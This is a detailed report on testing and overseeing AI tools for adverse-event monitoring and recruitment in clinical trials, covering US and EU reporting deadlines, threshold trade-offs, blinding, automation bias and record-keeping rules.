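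In April 2026, the FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026) invited comments on how to measure improvements in screening and recruitment, and on how to assess fairness across demographic and clinical subgroups. The proposed pilot covers only early-phase trials, and the notice sets no standards.

It is also unclear who should look for the missed patients. The sponsor is accountable for the trial, but privacy law generally prevents it from reading the records of people who haven't consented. The hospital has the records but no specific duty to audit the ones the tool didn't flag. Their contract could require the hospital to check a sample of these records and send the sponsor only the totals, showing how many eligible patients the tool found and missed in each group.

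## Testing a safety monitoring tool

A safety monitoring tool's misses can do more harm than a recruitment tool's. If it misses an adverse event, a participant may stay on a drug that is harming her, and the sponsor may miss a legal deadline for reporting the event. The reporting rules set no minimum performance for software, so sponsors have to work out which errors would delay or prevent a report and test for those.

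### Four jobs and their errors

A single product may find adverse events in notes or sensor data, code them, judge their seriousness and cause, and look for patterns across participants. Good results on one of these jobs are little evidence about the others. For the woman who fainted three weeks after her first dose, the errors could look like this:

| Job | What the tool should do | Possible error | Result |
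|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Pick out the nurse's note | Skip "passed out", or flag "no fainting" in someone else's note | Nobody assesses the faint, or staff waste time |
| Coding | Turn "passed out" into "syncope" | Choose a vaguer or wrong term | An unexpected reaction looks expected |
| Judging seriousness and cause | Note the hospital stay and weigh the drug against her heart disease | Treat the faint as minor, or as part of the disease | The report goes out late or not at all |
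| Detecting patterns | Compare faints between treatment groups | Miss a real difference, or raise an alarm over a chance one | Harm continues, or the trial stops for no reason |

Finding adverse events in notes is hard because the same words can describe different things. "Fainted in 2019", "sister faints often" and "call us if you feel faint" all mention fainting, but none describes an adverse event in the trial. "Found on the kitchen floor" may describe one without naming a symptom. A test set needs many examples of both kinds of note.

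The main difficulty with sensors is the number of readings. Suppose heart monitors check 200 participants once an hour for 30 days, or 144,000 times. A specificity of 99.9% would still produce 144 false alarms, some possibly caused by nothing more than a loose strap. The number of false alarms per participant per month (here about 0.7) is more useful to a site than the specificity. The protocol should also state which readings count as abnormal, as EU protocols already do for critical laboratory results.

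Coding errors do the most damage when they change whether a reaction counts as expected. Sponsors code events in MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary that groups everyday phrases under "preferred terms". In its questions and answers on EU trials, the European Commission tells sponsors to list expected reactions by preferred term and to avoid broad labels such as "infections". A reaction that is more specific or more severe than the listed term is unexpected. For example, if the list has only sepsis, septic shock that the drug may have caused still needs an expedited safety report. A model that codes septic shock as sepsis could cause the sponsor to miss the legal deadline for that report.

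An overall accuracy figure can hide differences in how errors affect expedited reporting. Suppose two tools each code 480 of 500 serious reactions correctly, an accuracy of 96%. One confuses 20 unlisted reactions with other unlisted reactions, so all 20 cases still reach the regulator, though under the wrong name. The other miscodes 20 unlisted reactions as listed ones, so the sponsor may not send an expedited report for any of them.

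Language models may be prone to a different error, because their training text covers so much general pharmacology. If similar drugs often cause fainting, a model could easily label the woman's faint "expected". Under US and EU rules, that label would be wrong unless this drug's own safety information lists fainting. Testers should include reactions that are typical of the drug's class but missing from its safety information.

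A tool that classifies events as serious only if they involve a hospital stay would miss events that are serious as a matter of medical judgement, such as a convulsion that doesn't lead to admission. In the US, an event is serious if either the investigator or the sponsor thinks it is, so a tool's classification of "not serious" can't override a clinician's view that it is.

Cause is harder to assess, and the US and EU treat it differently. In the US, the sponsor needs evidence suggesting that the drug caused the event. One case may be enough if the event is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. A single faint in a patient with heart failure would probably not be enough, so the sponsor would compare how often people faint in each treatment group. In the EU, the sponsor can't downgrade the investigator's opinion. If the investigator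 suspects the drug, the sponsor must treat the faint as a suspected reaction even if its own physicians disagree and its software gives a different result. Any report includes both the investigator's and the sponsor's opinions.

There is often no certain answer against which to test a tool that judges whether a treatment caused an adverse event, because physicians disagree about the same case. A useful test has two physicians judge each case separately and compares the tool with both. If the physicians agree with each other on 80% of cases and the tool agrees with each of them on 78%, the tool is about as consistent with them as they are with each other, though this doesn't show that any of their judgments are correct.

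### The legal deadlines

In the US, the sponsor's duty to report is in section 312.32 of the FDA's regulations, *IND safety reporting* (eCFR). An IND, or investigational new drug application, is the filing that allows a company to test an unapproved drug in people. In the EU, the duty is in the Clinical Trials Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). Both give sponsors 7 days to report the most dangerous reactions and 15 days to report other serious ones, but the periods start at different moments.

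| Step | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator tells the sponsor about a serious adverse event | Immediately | Without undue delay and within 24 hours of learning of it, unless the protocol exempts that kind of event |
| Sponsor reports a fatal or life-threatening reaction | Within 7 calendar days of first receiving the information | Within 7 days of becoming aware of the reaction |
| Sponsor reports any other serious reaction | Within 15 calendar days of determining that it qualifies | Within 15 days of becoming aware of the reaction |

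The sponsor's deadlines cover unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused. A separate rule, section 312.64, sets the US investigator's duty. The CRC Toolkit, a guide for trial coordinators, quotes this rule.

Several details of these rules affect how a sponsor should set up and test its software:

- A reaction can become life-threatening after the first report. In the EU, the sponsor then has 7 days from learning of the change, so the tool has to read later notes about cases it has already processed.
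- US sponsors must also report a clinically important rise in the rate of a serious suspected reaction, even one that is already listed. If a tool discards expected reactions, nobody can count them.
- Reactions to a comparator drug count too. CCMO's *(Serious) adverse events and SUSARs* explains this for trials in the Netherlands, where CCMO is the central research ethics committee. (A SUSAR is a suspected unexpected serious adverse reaction.) A tool that searches only for reactions to the new drug would miss them.
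- Some serious events are outcomes that the trial is designed to measure, such as deaths in a heart failure trial. The protocol can exempt these from the usual expedited reports. A tool that treats every death as reportable will ignore that exemption, but one that ignores every death could miss a fatal allergic reaction, which US sponsors must still report.

### Whether an unreviewed flag starts the clock

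A tool may flag a note days before anyone reads it. Neither the US rule nor the EU regulation mentions flags from software, so a sponsor has to work out from their general wording what effect a flag has.

Suppose sites upload their notes to the sponsor, whose tool searches them. A note arrives on 1 March and the tool flags it that day. A safety physician opens it on 5 March and finds an unexpected, life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused.

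On the most natural reading of the US rule, the 7 days run from 1 March, because the sponsor received the information when the note arrived. The report is due on 8 March, three days after the physician opened the note, and would be due then even if the tool had never flagged the note.

Under the safety reporting annex of Regulation (EU) No 536/2014, the reporting period starts once the sponsor has received a minimum set of information, including a coded participant, an identifiable reporter, the suspected drug and reaction, and a causality assessment. A flag alone has no causality assessment, or at least none by a person. The physician's judgement on 5 March would supply one, making the report due on 12 March. An authority could argue that the sponsor was already "aware" on 1 March because it had both the note and the flag. A sponsor in doubt can report early, because the regulation allows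 an incomplete first report. For a fatal or life-threatening reaction, the sponsor must complete that report within eight more days.

For less dangerous reactions, the US rule counts 15 days from the sponsor's determination that the case qualifies. A flag doesn't seem to be a determination. However, in April 2026 an FDA web page counted these 15 days from initial receipt as well. Only the regulation is binding, but a cautious sponsor would plan for the earlier date. US sponsors must also review safety information promptly, so they could break the rules by leaving flags unread even if no deadline had started.

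If the tool runs at the hospital, the EU's 24-hour limit starts when the investigator obtains "knowledge" of the event. Treating every flag as knowledge would make little sense when most flags are false, because the sponsor would receive hundreds of reports of events that never happened. But if a flag counted only once a person had read it, a site could postpone the deadline by not looking. An inspector might accept a flag going unread overnight, but probably not for two weeks.

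The FDA's draft guidance on AI doesn't settle this either. In a footnote about drugs already on the market, the FDA notes that sponsors remain responsible for safety surveillance and reporting "regardless of the technology utilized". When the clock starts may matter even more in the FDA's real-time trials (see the section on dealing with the regulator).

Until regulators give a clear answer, a sensible policy would be to have someone review every flag within one working day, starting with reactions that might be fatal or life-threatening. For those reactions, the sponsor should count the reporting deadline from the day the note arrived. The system should record when each note arrived, when the tool flagged it and when a person read it.

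### A search of 20,000 notes

Suppose a trial has produced 20,000 clinic notes, 40 of which describe a serious adverse event missing from the trial's records. The tool has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%.

| | Unreported serious event | No such event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the note | 38 | 399 | 437 |
| Tool does not flag it | 2 | 19,561 | 19,563 |
| Total | 40 | 19,960 | 20,000 |

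The tool raises about ten false flags for each true one, so its positive predictive value is less than 9%. It is still very useful because it reduces the reading: if checking a note takes three minutes, staff need about 22 hours to check the flagged notes, compared with 1,000 hours to read them all. Without the tool, staff would probably have found few of the 38 events.

The same tool can look far better in a test than in use. Only one note in 500 describes an unreported serious event, so a random sample of 2,000 notes would contain about four, too few to measure sensitivity. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) advises in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) that tests of tools for rare events may need enriched data, meaning a test set with a larger share of true cases. On a test set of 300 notes that describe such an event and 700 that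 don't, the tool would find 285 events and raise 14 false flags. Its positive predictive value would be 95%, and a sponsor that sees only this figure could plan for far too few reviewers.

The easiest extra cases to collect are events that sites have already reported, but staff noticed those without help, perhaps because the notes described them clearly. The tool is meant to find events that staff miss. A better test would have two clinicians read every note for a sample of participants, including notes from outside the trial clinic, and use the unreported events they find.

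Even a sensitivity measured on real notes may be imprecise. If the tool finds 38 of 40 events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 99%. In live use, the two missed events would be among 19,563 unflagged notes, and a random check of 1,000 of those notes would miss both about 90% of the time. It takes less work to compare each participant's admissions on hospital lists with the serious events in the trial's records and look into any that don't match. The site would have to sort out planned admissions by hand, such as those for an operation arranged before the trial.

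The sponsor also has to decide whether to count notes or events. One hospital stay may appear in a discharge letter, a clinic note and a record of a phone call. If the tool missed 5% of such notes and its errors were independent, it would miss all three about once in 8,000 such stays. Real errors are not independent, because later notes often copy earlier ones, but the tool will usually still find a larger share of events than of notes. Repeated notes also create duplicate flags, and counting each as a new event could make the drug look more dangerous than it is.

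### Choosing the threshold

The invented figures below show what might happen if the sponsor moved the tool's threshold, the score at which it flags a note. They again allow three minutes per flag.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Events found | Events missed | False flags | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.5% | 90% | 39 | 1 | 1,996 | 102 |
| Middle | 95% | 98% | 38 | 2 | 399 | 22 |
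| High | 80% | 99.5% | 32 | 8 | 100 | 7 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds six more events for about 15 extra hours of work, or two and a half hours per event. This is easy to justify when each event is serious. Lowering it from middle to low takes another 80 hours and finds only one more event. That may still be worthwhile if the event could be liver failure, but staff might protect participants better by using those 80 hours to phone them between visits.

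In practice, reviewers could recognise fewer events at the low threshold than at the middle one. At the middle threshold, about one flag in 11 is true. If reviewers overlooked one true flag in ten, they would recognise 34 of the 38 events. At the low threshold, only about one flag in 52 is true. If that made reviewers less careful and they overlooked one true flag in five, they would recognise 31 of 39. The sponsor should therefore choose the threshold by testing the tool and its reviewers together.

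False flags also cause delays. If a sponsor switches the tool on midway through a trial and runs it on all 20,000 existing notes, one person working 20 hours a week would need five weeks to check the flags from the low threshold. That is longer than either reporting deadline. Some of the events may also be months old, and if any qualify for reporting, the sponsor would have to report them as soon as possible.

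A single threshold is rarely best for every kind of event. The sponsor could set a low threshold for possible deaths, seizures and liver injury, and a higher one for less urgent events. It should choose the thresholds using development data, before measuring performance on the test data.

### Guidance written for marketed drugs

Most guidance on AI in drug safety concerns pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm, which companies and regulators do mainly after approval. The most detailed example is the report from CIOMS, an international body whose working groups have shaped drug safety practice since the 1980s. Experts from regulators, companies and universities wrote the report as a consensus document, so it is not binding. They chose general principles over detailed technical rules because they expected such rules to go out of date quickly.

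The principles cover risk, human oversight, validity, transparency, privacy, fairness and governance. CIOMS assesses risk much as the FDA's matrix does, by asking how much harm a wrong decision could do to people and whether the tool works unchecked or with a person. It recommends testing tools under realistic conditions and on a wide range of data sources, patients, medicines and events. It also wants developers to examine examples of correct and incorrect output, because an average score doesn't show which cases a tool gets wrong.

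The CIOMS report covers individual patient reports from any source, including trials, but its survey of existing tools describes mostly work on marketed drugs, much of it still experimental or in pilot studies. The tools in routine use do fairly narrow jobs. One codes the names of medicines in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of adverse event reports. Others find duplicate reports there and in the FDA's database, or sort incoming reports at the Swedish Medical Products Agency. CIOMS also lists early uses of large language models, such as summarising case narratives, screening scientific literature and drafting letters that ask reporters for more details. Drug companies may rely largely on vendors' products with no public description.

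This record is some evidence that AI can help process reports, but much weaker evidence that a language model can find an unreported event in a trial participant's notes. People write reports about a marketed drug because they suspect harm, so almost every report describes an event, whereas only one clinic note in 500 does in the example above.

A sponsor reading a study of a safety monitoring tool should check whether the test used reports or ordinary notes, how common the events were, and who supplied the correct answers. If the answers came from the site's own list of events, the study will count a real event that the site missed as a false flag, which makes the tool look worse than it is on the cases it is supposed to find.

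The FDA's main forum for discussing AI in drug safety, the Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program, also excludes clinical trials. The agency's drug centre announced it in June 2024. FDA's *CDER Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program (EDSTP)* acknowledges that companies may be unsure whether they can meet their safety duties with AI, and that FDA staff are still learning how to evaluate these tools. Companies with an approved drug can request a meeting of up to 90 minutes, as can vendors, CROs and academics who support safety work on approved drugs. The FDA accepts up to nine participants in a 12-month period.

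FDA's *Emerging Drug Safety Technology Meetings (EDSTM)* limits the meetings to technology for use after approval and excludes clinical research, although the agency recognises that the same tool may be useful before approval. The discussions bind neither side, and companies can't use them to get regulatory advice. A vendor could describe how its coding tool handles reports on marketed drugs, but the FDA wouldn't give an opinion on using the tool in a trial. The agency hopes to learn enough from the meetings to consider giving advice on specific technologies later.

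In its April 2026 request for information, the FDA asked which measures it should use to judge how quickly sponsors of early-phase trials detect and respond to safety signals. Sensitivity doesn't measure speed, and a tool that finds 95% of events within a day may protect participants better than one that finds 98% after a month.

### What changes in a trial

Much of the advice for marketed drugs applies equally to trials. Sponsors still need enriched test sets, careful checks of coding and a way to find duplicates. CIOMS reports that methods based on machine learning or probability detect duplicates better than simple rules, though rules are easier to set up. But trials differ enough in other respects that a tool that works after approval may fail or even do harm in a trial.

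One difference is that the drug's side effects aren't yet known. Early in development, the safety information may list no expected serious reactions, so every serious reaction that the drug may have caused counts as unexpected. A tool that searches only for the known side effects of similar drugs will miss any new ones. CIOMS expects AI in drug safety to move towards these "cold-start" problems, in which a model has to make predictions without data from earlier use of the drug. In the FDA's example, by contrast, the sponsor of Drug A already knew which reaction to look for.

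Developers can test for this by removing every example of one reaction, such as seizures, from the development data and then checking whether the tool finds seizures in the test data. If its sensitivity for seizures falls from 95% to 60%, the sponsor has a rough idea of how well it might detect a reaction that nobody has anticipated.

Finding patterns also works differently in a trial. Since the late 1990s, safety teams have used computers to search large databases of reports of suspected side effects, mostly with a method called disproportionality analysis. If 5% of the reports about a drug mention fainting, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs, the ratio of five suggests a possible problem. Analysts use this method because they don't know how many people took each drug or how many fainted without anyone reporting it. A trial has a known number of participants and usually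 a control group, so comparing rates directly gives much better evidence.

But the number of events is often small. Suppose 12 of 300 people on the drug faint, compared with 6 of 300 on placebo. If the drug had no effect, at least 12 of the 18 faints would still occur in the drug group about 12% of the time by chance. Now suppose a tool compares 200 kinds of event and raises an alert when a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. It could raise up to about ten false alerts for a harmless drug. A stricter threshold would reduce false alerts but could also miss a real danger. Physicians have to consider whether the drug could plausibly cause the event, how severe it is and whether it began soon after a dose.

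In December 2025, the FDA replaced its 2012 guidance on safety reporting in trials with *Sponsor Responsibilities* (FDA, 2025), which is final but non-binding. It includes recommendations on the two US reporting duties that require sponsors to analyse events across participants. The notice announcing it (FDA, 2025) lists added considerations for small programmes and rare diseases. The agency also revised its recommended approaches so that sponsors have less need to learn who received which treatment.

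Treatment assignments are sensitive because most large trials are blinded, so participants and investigators don't know who is receiving the drug. If they did, they might report symptoms differently. When a case may need an expedited report in the EU, the sponsor breaks the blind for that participant only and keeps the result from the people running the trial and analysing its data. The annex to Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 allows only data monitoring committees and people involved in safety reporting or ongoing safety evaluation to see unblinded information.

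An AI tool can undermine blinding without displaying a treatment code. If the drug often lowers a certain blood value, an investigator who sees an alert about that value can infer which treatment the participant is probably taking. Alerts that compare the groups reveal even more. Before the trial starts, the sponsor should decide who may see each kind of alert and test whether staff can guess the treatment from the alerts they receive. The sponsor can't withhold an alert that an investigator needs to keep a participant safe, but it can often limit the alert to the abnormal result and leave out the tool's explanation.

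The data monitoring committee, if the trial has one, or a separate safety team with access to the treatment codes should make any comparisons between groups. The committee needs to know when the sponsor switched the tool on or changed its threshold. Suppose sites reported 10 serious events a month before the tool was introduced and 16 a month afterwards. The tool may be finding events that staff used to miss, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the drug has become more dangerous.

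The comparison between groups should remain fair if the tool works equally well in both. The tool may work less well in the drug group if, for example, the drug causes a kind of confusion that nurses describe in unusual words. Suppose 20 people on the drug and 10 on placebo have a serious event, and the tool finds 60% of the events in the drug group but 90% in the placebo group. The committee would see 12 events in the drug group and 9 in the placebo group, so a doubled risk would look like a small difference. To check for this, someone with access to the treatment codes can have clinicians read a sample of unflagged notes from each group, without telling them which group the notes came from.

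## Giving people real oversight of the tool

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on a person checking the tool's output. The protection this gives depends on what that person can see, how much time they have and whether they are free to disagree with the tool. GCP is fairly clear about who is responsible for each decision, but it offers little guidance on how to review an AI output well.

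### Who has to decide

The EU has applied E6(R3) since 23 July 2025, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. The FDA issued it as final guidance that September, as Galio (2026) notes in *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*.

The ICH guideline makes a qualified physician, who must be an investigator or sub-investigator, responsible for medical care and medical decisions in the trial. Local rules may allow a dentist or another health professional to take this role. Investigators use trial data to decide who is eligible, what treatment participants get and whether they should continue. They should also review outside data that could affect these decisions, such as another hospital's records. If a tool's summary of the heart failure patient's history leaves out a stroke that another hospital treated, the investigator who relied on the summary is still responsible for enrolling her.

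Investigators can delegate tasks to people or organisations that are qualified and know the protocol, but investigators keep ultimate responsibility. How closely they supervise should depend on the risk to participants and the importance of the data. A coordinator could therefore sort flags with light supervision, but the investigator needs to consider personally whether a recent stroke rules someone out. Trained staff may also report serious adverse events. A language model's draft shouldn't count as the investigator's assessment of cause until the investigator has considered the case.

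The sponsor's main duty is to oversee the work it hands to a CRO or software vendor, including important work the vendor subcontracts. ICH expects the sponsor to judge whether a vendor is suitable and to have access to information such as performance metrics. A vendor that won't disclose how many cases its tool misses makes this very hard. The sponsor should also verify that sites enroll only eligible people, and give sites a way to report defects in the systems it provides. Under UK law, the sponsor's functions explicitly include developing and maintaining trial-specific computer systems, as the government guidance *Clinical trials for medicines* explains.

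A sponsor may suggest a vendor for work that is the site's responsibility, but the investigator makes the final decision on whether that vendor is appropriate. A site can therefore refuse a screening tool, although this may be awkward when the sponsor is paying for the trial.

### How closely a person watches

CIOMS describes three forms of human control, taken from the European Commission's ethics guidelines on AI. A "human in the loop" can intervene in every decision, for example by approving each output. A "human on the loop" supervises the system, perhaps by checking samples, and steps in when something goes wrong. A "human in command" decides whether and when to use the system, and can overrule it.

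Supervision from a distance works only if someone can correct an error before it does harm. If a supervisor checked a sample of the Drug A model's decisions every Friday, a participant wrongly sent home on Monday could already have had a life-threatening reaction. A tool that suggests candidates for a trial leaves much more time to fix mistakes.

A pre-screening tool often has different levels of oversight for different patients. In the earlier example of 10,000 records, a coordinator approves or rejects each of the 670 flags, so those patients have a human in the loop. The other 9,330 have at most a human on the loop, and only if someone samples the records the tool rejected. If a protocol describes the oversight only as "a human in the loop", readers can't see this difference.

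CIOMS wants some human oversight in every case, and a risk assessment to justify any process without a person in or on the loop. It gives clinical trial cases as an example of a high-risk context. It accepts that a company may start with frequent checks and reduce them as confidence grows, but a single trial may be too small to justify reducing them much. If a tool handles the first 40 serious cases without an error, its true error rate could still be about 7%.

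The first of the joint FDA and EMA principles is "human-centric by design". The EMA explains in one sentence that AI should align with ethical and human-centric values. The principle supports human control in general, but a sponsor can't tell from it who must approve an output or how closely they should review it.

### Testing the person and the tool together

When a person works with the model, both the FDA draft and the joint principles recommend that sponsors test the person and the model together.

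A coordinator and the tool together can perform very differently from the tool alone. Suppose the coordinator recognises 90% of the 180 eligible patients whom the tool flags, and mistakenly accepts 5% of the 490 false flags. Together they put forward 162 eligible patients and about 25 ineligible ones. The share of listed patients who are eligible rises from 27% to 87%, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%. A coordinator who checks only flagged patients can remove people from the list but can't add eligible patients the tool missed.

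The FDA leaves the design of the test to the sponsor. A good test would compare staff alone, the tool alone and staff using the tool. This would show whether staff review improves on the tool's results, and whether staff perform worse with the tool than without it.

The most relevant example is a randomised study of cancer pre-screening, published in Nature Communications and co-led by Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University. Massive Bio, a trial-matching company, reports in *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching* that two research coordinators reviewed 356 charts of patients with lung or colorectal cancer, either alone or with an AI that highlighted relevant details. Their accuracy was 76.1% with the AI and 71.5% without it. The AI alone was less accurate than the staff, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer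 clinical trials*.

The AI reduced errors by about a sixth, but nearly a quarter of the results were still wrong. Parikh reports in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* that with the AI, staff accuracy rose from 81% to 91% on biomarkers but fell on ECOG performance status, a score of how well a patient copes with daily activities. Reviewing a chart took about 37 minutes with or without the AI. Parikh interprets this to mean that staff spent less time finding information and more time checking the AI's work.

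The study had only two coordinators, so it can't show how much the benefit differs between reviewers. Mendel.ai, an AI company, funded the study, though Winship reports that the company had no role in the design or analysis. Parikh's disclosures for the conference abstract, *Effect of human-AI teams on oncology prescreening*, include an ownership interest in Mendel. The coordinators reviewed charts regardless of what the AI had concluded, so the result supports using AI to assist full chart review. It is much weaker evidence for having staff check only the flagged records.

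### When reviewers trust the tool too much

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output. In the cancer study, staff who used the AI did worse than staff without it in areas where the AI was badly wrong. Parikh also found the opposite problem, which he calls confirmation bias. When the AI was right but staff doubted it, staff using the AI did worse than the AI alone. A general warning to trust the tool less would probably reduce the first kind of error and increase the second. Telling staff which criteria the tool handles badly would be more useful.

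Reviewers are especially likely to overlook rare errors, a problem CIOMS calls the "low prevalence effect". A more accurate tool can therefore make human review less effective. Suppose a coding tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 reports and reviewers catch 80, leaving 20. An improved version makes only 20 errors, but reviewers who rarely see one catch just eight, leaving 12. The tool's errors have fallen by 80%, but uncorrected errors have fallen by only 40%.

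Hallucinations are also hard to spot because they read fluently, and an extract from a patient's record can leave out relevant details. Yin and colleagues found a pooled sensitivity of 0.80 for tools that identify eligibility details in patients' records, so a reviewer who reads only the extract may miss about one in five.

Some systems select which cases a person reviews. The system Rosenthal describes settled 61.9% of cases automatically and sent the rest to reviewers. Among the 731 patients in the test, that would leave about 450 without a human check. This may be reasonable, since the overall sensitivity was 98.4%, but it relies on the tool's errors being concentrated in the cases it marks as uncertain, because reviewers would not see errors in the others.

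A site can limit automation bias by hiding the tool's answer until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. This takes longer, so the site might do it only for criteria that protect patients, such as excluding people who have had a recent stroke.

A much larger study of breast screening shows how to test radiologists and AI as a team and count the cancers they miss. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds and which include cancers that the radiologists overlooked. The rate was, if anything, lower in the AI group, and the radiologists' workload fell by 44%. If the radiologists had relied too heavily on the AI, the rate would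 probably have risen.

Recruitment has no equivalent of an interval cancer. In safety monitoring, the closest is a hospital admission that doesn't appear in the trial's records.

### Why checking the flags can't find the misses

In the 10,000-record example, the coordinator cannot find the 20 eligible patients among the 9,330 rejected records by reading the 670 flagged records, no matter how carefully.

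The hospital could look for missed patients by auditing a random sample of the rejected records. A 5% audit would cover about 467 records and find one of the 20 missed patients on average, but it would have a 36% chance of finding none (0.95 to the twentieth power). At 20 minutes per record, the audit would take about 156 hours, compared with 223 hours for checking all the flags. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missed patient, the hospital would have to read about 1,300 rejected records.

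The audit doesn't measure the tool very precisely either. If it finds one missed patient, the 95% confidence interval for the total number missed runs from one to about 110. Given the 180 patients the tool found, its sensitivity could be from about 62% to 99%. Even if the audit finds nobody, the tool could still have missed about 60 patients.

### Better ways to look for them

The table compares a random audit with four other remedies, using invented but plausible assumptions. For the targeted audit, 12 of the 20 missed patients are among 1,000 records that are sparse or scored just below the cut-off. The second method finds 80% of the missed patients and wrongly flags 3% of the others. A lower cut-off raises the tool's sensitivity to 95% but reduces specificity to 88%. For the known test cases, staff add 50 records of patients they know are eligible, and the tool flags 45.

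| Remedy | Extra records to read | Hours | Missed patients found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% audit | 467 | 156 | 1 |
| Targeted audit of the same size | 467 | 156 | 5 or 6 |
| Second method | 295 | 98 | 16 |
| Lower cut-off | 696 | 232 | 10 |
| Known test cases | 45 | 15 | 0 |

The second method does best here only because the example assumes its errors are independent of the tool's. If both depend on the same sparse notes, the second method might find only three or four of the missed patients. It should use different information where possible, such as prescriptions or referral lists. CIOMS suggests running an independent model in parallel, but a second person can help too. In *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification*, physicians differed widely in how many suitable patients they found for breast cancer trials, yet at least one of them identified 18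 of the 19 candidates. ChatGPT's sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the trial, so a hospital should test any second method on the trial it will be used for.

A targeted audit finds more patients than a random one for the same work, but only if staff guess correctly where the misses are. A lower cut-off is simple to apply, but it more than doubles the coordinator's work and still finds only half of the missed patients.

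Measuring the tool's performance on cases with known answers takes little work once someone has assembled them, but it doesn't find real patients the tool has missed. If the tool flags 45 of 50 cases that it should flag, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 78% to 97%. The result is misleading if the test cases are easier than real ones. Staff can also use known cases to test reviewers, by mixing wrong outputs in with correct ones. CIOMS recommends doing this in a training environment. For safety tools, this keeps fictitious cases out of the live system, where they could end up in a report to a regulator.

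For recruitment, it would be sensible to combine a second method to find more patients with a small random audit to detect unexpected misses. A safety tool may need a stronger response. If it starts to rate serious cases as non-serious, CIOMS suggests, as one option, that people review every case rated non-serious until someone has understood and fixed the problem.

### Signs that the oversight works

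The time a reviewer spends on each case is better evidence that they examined the output than a signature, which shows only that they approved it. A coordinator with 10 hours a week for pre-screening would need 22 weeks to check 670 flagged records at 20 minutes each. If the sponsor wants the list in four weeks, the coordinator has less than four minutes for each record. The sponsor should do this calculation before the trial and then hire more staff, extend the deadline or narrow the search.

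The override rate, meaning how often reviewers reject the tool's output, is useful only in comparison with the tool's error rate. About 73% of the flags in the recruitment example are wrong, so a coordinator who rejects only 10% of them can't be checking properly. For a coding tool that is 96% accurate, an override rate of about 4% would look right, but it could still be misleading. Suppose the tool miscodes 40 of 1,000 reports. A reviewer corrects 20 of these errors and wrongly changes 20 correct codes. The override rate is exactly 4%, yet 40 reports are still wrong. The sponsor therefore needs to know how many wrong outputs reviewers correct and how many right ones they spoil, which it can learn from known test cases. (The next section covers how to record overrides.)

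Training should cover the particular tool as well as AI in general. CIOMS recommends teaching staff which outputs need human judgement because of the tool's known limitations. In the cancer study, that would have included ECOG performance status. CIOMS also advises that the people in a team test have the same qualifications as those who will do the work. A test with senior oncologists is weak evidence of how well a new coordinator will perform.

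Finally, someone must have the authority to stop the tool. The sponsor and each site could name that person in advance and agree on what would trigger a pause, such as the tool missing a death or a second patient being enrolled despite a recent stroke. They also need enough trained staff to do the work by hand, because the deadlines for safety reports still apply when the software is off. For this reason, CIOMS recommends including AI in the company's business continuity plan. A rehearsal or a record of an earlier pause is better evidence that the plan works than a written procedure.

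### An essential safeguard or a formality?

One reason for human review is that an investigator can examine a patient, ask about a stroke that the notes don't mention and notice when an answer makes no medical sense. In the cancer study, people with AI were more accurate overall than either people or AI alone. CIOMS's *Working groups* warns that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could remove the value that people add. A participant who is harmed should also be able to find out which person made the decision.

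One objection to human review is that a tired person approving hundreds of outputs may add little except someone to blame, while the sponsor uses the review to justify a lower risk rating. This is a good argument against quick checks, but it is much weaker against reviewers who have enough time and their own sources of information. A sponsor should claim that human review lowers the risk only if a test of the reviewers and the tool together shows that the reviewers correct a substantial share of the tool's serious errors.

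Guidance doesn't settle how much work a reviewer can reasonably do. Under E6(R3), investigators need enough time and qualified staff, but ICH sets no limit on how many AI outputs one person should check in a day. The FDA draft doesn't specify how many reviewers a team test needs, or whether they should have a normal workload during the test. A test in which reviewers have 20 minutes per record could greatly overstate how well they would do with four minutes.

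The guidance also leaves open how to judge whether reviewers are competent to oversee the tool. E6(R3) requires people to be qualified by education, training and experience, which a site can document without checking whether they can spot a wrong output. The problem may grow as tools take over routine work. CIOMS expects AI to reduce the size and experience of the drug safety workforce, and a reviewer who has never coded cases by hand may find it harder to recognise a bad code. Sponsors could have reviewers handle some cases without the tool each month, which would maintain their skills and provide a regular comparison with the tool's results.

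## Keeping records and controlling changes to the model

Years after a trial ends, an inspector may want to know why a coordinator overruled an AI tool and which version was running that day. No regulator has published detailed rules on what to record about AI tools in trials, so sponsors and sites have to apply the general rules for computer systems. These work fairly well for records but less well for changes, because they were mostly written for software that stays the same until its owner decides to alter it.

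### Rules for any computer system in a trial

In the US, the main law is Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which has governed electronic records and signatures since 1997. It applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require. Organisations must validate the systems that hold these records, limit access to authorised people and keep a secure audit trail of when operators create, change or delete records. A change must not hide the earlier entry. A signature must show who signed, when, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

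Whether Part 11 covers a pre-screening tool's output may depend on whether the patient joins the trial. FDA rules require investigators to keep case histories for people who receive the drug or serve as controls. If a patient joins, the output that helped establish her eligibility could become part of her case history. Output about a patient who never joins probably wouldn't be part of one. Part 11 more clearly covers output from safety tools, because adverse events belong in the case history.

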